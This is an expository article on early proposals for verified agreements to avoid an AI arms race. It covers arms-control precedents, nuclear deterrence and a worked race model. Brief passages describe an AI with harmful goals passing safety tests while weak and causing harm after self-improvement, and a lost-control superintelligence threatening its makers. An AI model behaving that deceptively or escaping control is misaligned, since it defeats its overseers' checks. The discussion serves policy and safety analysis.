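# Early proposals for verified agreements on an intelligence explosion, 2009–2018

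## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the first calls to control it

Between 2009 and 2018, a small group of researchers asked whether rival states or laboratories could agree to develop advanced artificial intelligence without racing one another, and whether each could check that the others were keeping the agreement. Nobody had yet built such AI, but the researchers were responding to the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability that follows once AI systems can design better AI systems. The nearest precedent was nuclear arms control, and much of the early writing concerns how far it applies to AI.

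### Good's argument and its later form

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities would also design better machines than humans could. Its successors would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Many writers call this event "the singularity", though others use the word more loosely for any accelerating technological change.

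Academics mostly ignored Good's article until the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument step by step in *The Singularity*. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after; and if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than many advocates expected (Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000). Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

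Chalmers gives a simple condition for the explosion itself. Suppose that humans can build a machine with δ times their own level of some measurable ability, where δ is greater than 1, and that the ability to build successors grows at least in proportion. Each generation then exceeds the last by a factor of at least δ, and the nth generation reaches at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, forty-nine generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. The weak point is the assumption of proportional growth. If a gain of 10 percent led only to a further 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the series would level off about 21 percent above the human starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural objection, but still finds proportional growth plausible because fairly small differences in design ability among humans, such as those between Alan Turing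 and an average person, seem to produce very large differences in what they design.

This arithmetic doesn't include the length of a generation, which is the number that matters for treaties. Forty-nine generations would take nearly a century at two years each, but less than a year at a week each. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985 that the intervals would shrink, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave a numerical example. If machines design the processors they run on and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and (physical limits aside) the whole series ends within four years. Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other.

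Chalmers qualifies all three premises with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or an energy shortage would be a situational defeater. Motivational defeaters are choices: humanity might be able to cause an intelligence explosion but decide not to, or some people might use legal, financial or military means to prevent the rest from causing one. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though it was far from obvious to him that there would be any, or that prevention could succeed indefinitely. A discussion at West Point, the US Army's academy, gave one reason for doubt. The cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to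 develop it first. A 2011 extended abstract by Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong discusses the same conflict between Chalmers's motivational defeaters and the pressure of an arms race.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

If restraint depends on what rivals do, each of them has to know what the others are doing. Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate tasks in arms control, where rivals agree to limit what they build, hold or use. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification is using monitoring and inspection to judge whether the party is keeping its commitments. Enforcement is stopping, reversing or punishing a violation.

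New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, gives an example of each. Neither country could deploy more than 1,550 warheads, and each gave the other a list of the number of warheads on each missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, an inspecting team could then pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect sensitive information, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

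Mauricio Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that a country can lie with some safety if it reports only a national total, whereas a single visit can expose a lie if it reports site by site. Such lists do less to expose sites that a government leaves off them. Baker writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making any, at first built its inspections around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programmes behind those undeclared facilities were either uncovered by other means or dropped by the governments before any produced a weapon.

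Enforcement was weaker because no court or police force stands above the parties to an arms treaty. Miles Brundage and his co-authors explain in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that such treaties generally rely on reciprocity, with each side complying because the other does. In February 2023, Russia suspended its compliance with New START, saying that Western support for Ukraine made inspections impossible (Breaking Defense, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it, according to the political science site Good Authority.

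Its drafters had also worried about breakout, in which a country leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they therefore capped each country's launchers at 800, including those out of service. Otherwise either country could have kept a large legal reserve and deployed it suddenly.

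### Joy's relinquishment and the replies to it

Calls to hold back machines are much older than any plan for checking that people comply. Bill Joy (2000), a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the most discussed modern one in an essay for *Wired* magazine. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might replicate themselves, and because anyone can copy ideas, which, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined. Some people proposed moving beyond Earth, and others proposed building defensive shields against each technology, but Joy thought these schemes were undesirable, unachievable or both. He saw relinquishment, or giving up a line of technology altogether, as the only option left, and he included limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

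Joy saw the relinquishment of biological weapons as an encouraging precedent. The United States had abandoned their development without preconditions, reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create but that hostile states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy considered verifying relinquishment a difficult but not unsolvable problem, and suggested that it generally gets harder as the forbidden activity becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Joy admitted that this would make relinquishment hard to verify in robotics and genetics. Both have civilian and military uses, and inspectors would have to examine companies' computer systems as well as their buildings.

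To make that bearable, Joy wanted new protections for intellectual property. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of ethical conduct, like doctors' Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice.

The precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The essay asks for a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. Yet Baker finds only two major arms control agreements outside the nuclear field since the Second World War that include verification requirements, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. The biological weapons convention is not one of them. The American decision to give up biological weapons did not depend on verifying what other countries did, because the government had concluded that developing them would make the country less safe. A government that expects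 to gain from advanced AI would not have the same reason to hold back. The oath binds only the people who take it, so a laboratory determined to race can hire people who have not.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. He held that the developments were inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Later replies were more specific. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), collected many of them in a survey of proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained relinquishment", in which governments ban some dangerous aspects of a technology but let general work continue. James Hughes objected that a ban only moves the technology to other countries. He also thought biological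 weapons were a bad example, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and no clear line would divide safe AGI research from dangerous AGI research. Several writers warned that one country's limits might even lead others to go faster, because the first developer stood to gain so much.

### Shulman's paper of 2009

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed this dispute. According to its abstract, several authors had called for regulation to slow AI development, because an intelligence explosion would move too fast for human deliberation or supervision, and more time beforehand would help to ensure that intelligent machines were safe and broadly beneficial. Various proponents of the singularity hypothesis replied that competition between regulatory jurisdictions would defeat such attempts, and sometimes cited the failures of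 nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman's stated aim was to discuss how intelligent software differs from the historical experience with nuclear weapons.

The argument from competing jurisdictions is strong against regulation by a single country. It succeeds against an agreement that every serious contender has joined only if members can cheat undetected, or cheat openly without consequences. That depends on verification and enforcement, and the answer may be different for AI than for warheads.

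Sotala and Yampolskiy reported two fairly hopeful arguments from the paper. The first was that such a destabilising technology might give world leaders reason to cooperate more than usual. The second was that early AI systems might help by analysing surveillance data for signs that someone was building a more advanced one. They countered the first with Mark Gubrud's view that automation could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. They cautiously supported regulation, mainly because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios. They gave up on broad relinquishment because they found no case of humanity permanently giving up a technology with so many uses.

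### The texts, 2009 to 2018

Two works followed Shulman's paper in 2010. One was Chalmers's journal article, and the other was a technical report in which Shulman discussed whole brain emulation (software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain) and suggested that AI systems could serve as treaty inspectors. Shulman and Armstrong's extended abstract followed in 2011. In 2012 the economist James Miller published a popular book, *Singularity Rising*, in which he foresaw rival nations going all out to build the first "ultra-AI". In 2013 Armstrong, Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom issued a technical report with a mathematical model of teams racing to build AI. That year Brian Tomasik also posted an essay on international cooperation, which he later revised and the Center on Long-Term Risk now hosts. In 2014 Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and Grant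 Wilson proposed a treaty on dangerous emerging technologies in a law review article. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey appeared online that December and in a physics journal's 2015 volume. A journal published the race model in 2016.

*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI Roadmap Institute workshop on how to avoid a race for AGI. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported on a second workshop, which the Czech company GoodAI organised in Tokyo in October 2017, as Rosa (2017) announced on a personal blog. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, held a strategy meeting on AGI and the great powers, and Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote a white paper based on it. Gordon Worley (2018) released a preprint, *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation*, the same year.

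The list leaves out minor pieces, but it is short, and the same people appear in it repeatedly. Chalmers thanks Shulman for comments. Armstrong worked on the 2011 abstract, the race model and the 2018 white paper. Yampolskiy co-wrote the survey and the white paper, and Olga Afanasjeva contributed to the white paper and both workshop reports. The white paper's ten authors came from nonprofits, companies and universities, and none listed a government post.

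Little of this work took place in academic settings. Chalmers observed in 2010 that discussion of the singularity had largely taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute, Shulman's employer. In *Can intelligence explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Shulman and Armstrong put their extended abstract on a blog, where a reader asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration. Miller contributed a passage from *Singularity Rising* to an online discussion of Tomasik's essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. Citations were also imprecise. The survey lists Shulman's 2009 paper without a date, and Tomasik's essay credits it to Shulman and Armstrong together.

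Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by specialists in AI, international relations and national security. The University of Pennsylvania centre commissioned the papers with RAND, the American policy research organisation.

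## Why this race was thought more dangerous than the nuclear one

In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong compared a race to an intelligence explosion with the race to build the atomic bomb and found three important differences. A small lead in AI research might produce an enormous military disparity, the research itself might cause a global catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify and enforce. They concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

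### How a small lead could become decisive

Shulman and Armstrong worried less about AI weapons than about how quickly a country with advanced AI could invent other technologies. By 2011 drones had taken on a much larger role in war without upsetting the balance between the leading militaries, because a country slightly behind in drones could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a government might launch an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, to gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years. If it then set off an intelligence explosion, rivals only months behind could end up many generations behind in technology. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap that wide was much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Later writers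 call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate all rivals.

Gaps of months or years between rival projects would not be unusual. The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain was seven years behind even though it had formally taken part in the project.

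Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country is six months behind another and that the leader's intelligence explosion makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same starting point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. The technological gap is the lag multiplied by the speed-up, so the four years between the American and Soviet tests would become forty. If the follower then has an identical explosion and both continue at ten times the old speed, it stays six months behind, which still amounts to five years of progress at the old speed. If research keeps accelerating instead, the technological gap widens.

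Copying would shrink the leader's advantage. A follower that obtained each of the leader's discoveries within a month would be behind by only ten months of progress at the old speed, however slow its own researchers were. Shulman and Armstrong therefore treated the balance between a project's internal growth and the spread of its technology to others as a main factor in whether one country could have an intelligence explosion to itself.

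If one could, they expected it to secure a monopoly on the technology and military power. This would take far fewer resources and lives than the United States would have had to spend to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949. Any state that distrusted a rival with such power, or wanted the power for itself, would have a strong incentive to advance AI research and put the most capable systems under government control.

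### Accidents during development

The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether testing a bomb could kill everyone by starting a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal analysis supported this in 1946, after the tests had taken place. Shulman and Armstrong thought the episode was weak evidence about whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of global catastrophe, because the risk had looked so small.

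They expected the risk from AI to be more serious than the risk from nuclear weapons. They drew on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had argued in 2007 that acquiring resources and defending against attack would be useful to systems with many different goals. A system with harmful goals could therefore pass safety tests while it was weak and cause great harm once it had improved itself.

They thought that developers with abundant time and a careful, centralised effort could very probably avoid disaster by dropping risky approaches in favour of safer ones. A race would take that time away. It would also create a collective action problem, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner. A state deciding whether to skip a safety check would consider its own improved chance of winning but not the danger to everyone else.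 The 2013 race model expresses this trade-off mathematically.

One such trade-off involves computing power. More of it would let AI systems run faster or in more copies, which would speed up research but leave humans unable to supervise the work in detail. Systems working at that pace would also need very general decision methods, which are harder to predict and constrain. The states with the most optimistic estimates of the risk would be the most willing to accept it, which would give them an advantage in the race. One reckless contender could therefore endanger everyone even if most governments were cautious.

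In the 2025 Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage argued that rivalry was already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps argued in the same collection that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Kreps thought the greatest danger lay in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments might misjudge their rivals' capabilities or intentions. This is a serious point about war by miscalculation, but it doesn't address accidents, because governments could understand each other's projects perfectly and still build something that none of them could control.

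### More to gain from agreement, and more in the way

A new nuclear power is a limited threat to most states. Deterrence has been fairly stable, the existing nuclear powers protect their allies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An AI project capable of an intelligence explosion would endanger every state, through an accident or the dominance of whoever succeeded. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had much stronger reasons to reach an agreement than in the nuclear case.

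An agreement on AI would also be harder to verify and enforce than one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research could proceed with only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Verification would therefore require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout each participating country. A state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might also be able to withstand any later sanctions.

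Later writers disagree about how much of the verification problem remains. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often nearly identical, so inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about agreements against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that building it would take data centres and chip factories on a scale that only well-resourced states control, and that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Their expectation about scale weakens the 2011 picture of research that needs little visible equipment. It is harder to accept that the project would be easy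 to distinguish now that companies sell their most capable general-purpose models to the public.

Despite these dangers, Shulman and Armstrong did not recommend a ban. Each advance in AI offered economic and humanitarian gains that far outweighed its immediate drawbacks, while the intelligence explosion was distant, novel and unpredictable. A government would have to give up benefits its voters could see to prevent something many of them had never heard of. Superhuman AI also promised better health, greater wealth and help with problems such as climate change. A ban would therefore seem to require strong evidence of very high near-term risks.

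Managed development was a less demanding proposal in which states would keep developing AI, but under an agreement that prevented a race, required more rigorous safety measures and shared the benefits among all the powers. Sharing matters because it makes winning less valuable, which gives each state less reason to cheat. A recent proposal for laboratories follows the same approach. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

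The 2011 abstract also describes a less comfortable route to slow development. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on the next steps. This might work, but only after someone had won the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a national monopoly could become permanent, possibly as a totalitarian state.

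Nuclear diplomacy is a less encouraging comparison now than it was in 2011. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. The centre doubts that treaties like those of the superpower era can work among three nuclear peers, but it sees some room for agreements on AI in nuclear systems, where concern about AI has already led to modest progress.

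### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The argument about leads holds only if a large technological advantage can overcome a nuclear arsenal. According to Katzke and Futerman, AI would have to produce an extremely rapid leap in military capability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and also undermine the rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

Nuclear strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. In an interview with Rodriguez in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

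Submarines are the hardest targets for a disarming strike. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are quiet enough that nuclear submarines have collided without detecting each other. AI might find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile launchers that move by road are more exposed, because AI could search satellite images for them far faster than human analysts can, but Lalwani told Rodriguez that netting and decoys would make any detection less certain.

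In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon thinks these difficulties are close to decisive. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse it against the real target. Even a very intelligent system would therefore struggle to give a leader a reliable probability of success. A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle a bomb into a city or hide one offshore. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to avoid missile defences, suggests that states look for such alternatives.

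Fearon's best example is North Korea. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A gap of many technological generations doesn't by itself allow one country to disarm another. Fearon also points out that a brilliant weapon design still depends on factories, supply chains and military training. Calculations about the size of a lead apply to ideas, so making research ten times faster need not produce submarine detectors ten times as fast.

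In the main reply, Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, "windows of vulnerability" could open. Some advances would also be hard for a rival to notice. A rival could see a government filling the ocean with sensors, but there might be no outward sign that the government had become much better at analysing data it already collected. Winter-Levy still expected the laws of physics, the need for testing and slow military bureaucracies to restrain an attacker, even in a very fast intelligence explosion. Leaders may also hold back, as American leaders did when only the United States had the bomb.

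A second reply is that nobody can list what a superintelligent system might invent. Fearon accepts that his argument would fail against highly effective mind control, but thinks people can't usefully discuss policy if they may imagine any capability at all. That is a reasonable rule for planning, though it doesn't show that the unimagined capabilities are impossible.

On balance, Fearon's side has the stronger case against a reliable disarming strike, at least while factories and armed forces change much more slowly than software. But the danger of the race doesn't depend entirely on whether such a strike is possible, because governments act on what they believe. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney accepts that dozens of warheads might survive even an attack with speculative AI weapons. He still thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total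 disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Karl Mueller also argues in the Perry World House collection that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible.

Katzke and Futerman base their case against racing on the same point. If superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, so the assumption that motivates the race also makes it dangerous. They add that a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Nuclear deterrence does not protect against such an accident, so the second part of the 2011 argument would hold even if Fearon were right about the first.

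### The size of the lead in 2026

The two leading contenders are now the United States and China, and estimates of the gap between them vary with the test. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, but Bloomberg's figures also show the gap narrowing.

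Harder tests show a much larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026), published by British and American government institutes, examined how well a leading Chinese model could carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

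In late October, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis made its general index harder by adding realistic software engineering, scientific tasks and more unpublished questions. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one. It scored 47, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 (2026), an AI entrepreneur, reports these figures in the Chinese article *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") and suspects that AI systems' growing ability to improve AI may be part of the reason.

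These scores can't go directly into the arithmetic, which needs a lag measured in time. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months. In a related measurement, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. With the tenfold speed-up from the illustration, a nine-month lag would equal seven and a half years of progress at the old rate.

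Theft could make the lag much shorter. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that China could steal an American superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. He wanted laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. The closest precedent is the Soviet bomb, which also relied on espionage.

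A stolen model would still need computers to run on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Delaney notes that China's smaller share might keep it from competing even with the same models. The American lead may therefore last longer in hardware than in software.

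### The speed of progress

The calculation also depends on the speed-up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, provides some of the most striking evidence. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in the trend in February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. If loss tracked all technological progress, which it doesn't, a six-month lag at the new speed would equal about three and a half years at the old one.

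There are good reasons to doubt that this is the start of an explosion. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep slope would reflect a company catching up and would not last.

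Broader measures of capability give mixed evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still receiving posts in November 2026, nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, but an intelligence explosion should make the same company speed up repeatedly.

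Researchers who know this evidence still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is and when it might happen. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind described one in which better software alone, running on a fixed stock of computers, might produce ten years of progress in six months. At that twentyfold speed-up, a six-month lag would amount to ten years of progress at the earlier pace. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. They agreed that even Erdil's odds were high enough to justify a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global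 treaty might be necessary.

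## A model of teams racing to build AI first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a race to build AI in which teams are tempted to skip safety checks. They found that the race usually becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when the teams are more hostile to one another. To their surprise, they also found that knowledge of the teams' capabilities can increase the danger, which complicates the case for any treaty that depends on inspection.

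### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, meaning its skill at building AI, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works is the winner's s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

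Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values of e above 1, at which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution can raise a team's score by 1 at most. If µ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so dropping precautions rarely changes which team wins. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being slightly less careful than the others.

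The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They might reach it gradually, with each team reducing its safety a little in response to the others' reductions. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows the capability of all the teams.

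### Teams that know nothing

Without information, the teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. An AI built at safety level s is worth s to the team that builds it and s(1 − e) to a rival, so winning is worth an extra se. The expected gain from lowering safety is therefore εse/µ.

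The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

This applies when µ is less than en, and the risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). When µ is larger, the teams take complete precautions, because s can't exceed 1, and the risk is zero.

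With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level and the risk are both 1/2. Each team has an expected utility of 0.25, because it has an even chance of winning and its AI then has an even chance of working. If both teams took complete precautions, each would have an expected utility of 0.5. But if only one did so, the other could get more than 0.5 by taking fewer precautions, so neither can rely on the other's restraint.

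With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do. Lower enmity raises safety and reduces the risk. If e falls to 0.5 with two teams, en equals µ and the risk disappears.

### Teams that know their own or everyone's capability

A team that knows its own capability x can adjust its precautions to it. If higher capability always means a higher score, the team wins when every rival has a lower capability, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Lowering safety by ε lets it overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. Those rivals are also slightly more careful, so the cut overtakes more of them than it otherwise would. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, then setting the gain equal to the cost gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). The solution is

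s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Capable teams take more care because they are likely to win anyway, while weak teams gamble. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3.

When all capabilities are public, the important number is Δ, the leader's margin over the next team. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to compete once these are equal, which gives the leader's safety level:

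s = Δ/e,

also up to a maximum of 1. A leader far ahead can be careful, but one with a close rival takes almost no precautions. Two teams with µ = 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so at e = 1 the risk is again 2/3.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Information | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Private | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
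| Public | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

### What inspectors would change

The 2013 report's abstract goes too far in stating that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. According to the body of the report, having no information is always safest, but whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and on µ. In the table, public information is clearly safer than private at e = 0.5.

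Inspection moves the race from private to public information, because a state already knows something about its own capabilities and inspectors tell it about its rivals. For two teams, this leaves the risk unchanged at e = 1 and reduces it at e = 0.5. The increase from 0.50 to 0.67 comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which they would do without inspectors.

Inspection can still increase the risk when skill matters more. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 3, the risk is zero without information, about 0.15 with private information and about 0.30 with public information. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if its capability is low, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, the winner takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability. As µ grows, the private risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ and the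 public risk only in proportion to 1/µ.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it. That case is less plausible now that laboratories test every new model and compare it with their rivals'. The practical choice today is mostly between private and public information.

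They suggested encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. A government needs to know something about its rivals to rely on a treaty, but it may become less careful if it learns that a rival is close behind.

Separating capability, c, from safety, s, in a team's score removes much of this conflict. The information in the three cases is about capability. No team in the model can observe a rival's safety level or make a binding promise about its own. An inspector could in principle confirm that a laboratory had taken the agreed precautions without disclosing how advanced its AI was. Later designs for inspectors that reveal little were meant to do this.

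### Adding a verified minimum

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a safety minimum in their model, but one is easy to add. Take two teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, and suppose that inspectors ensure that neither goes below a safety level of 0.8. Cutting safety by a further ε would add 0.8ε to a team's expected utility and subtract 0.5ε, so both teams would go lower if they could, and they stay at the minimum. The risk of disaster falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each team's expected utility rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so both have a reason to sign an agreement. With five teams, the same minimum reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.2.

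Now suppose that one of the two teams can cheat without detection. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.69. Its expected utility rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, but the honest team's falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and the risk of disaster rises to 0.27. Because the team gains so little by cheating, a modest penalty would deter it, provided that inspectors had a reasonable chance of catching it.

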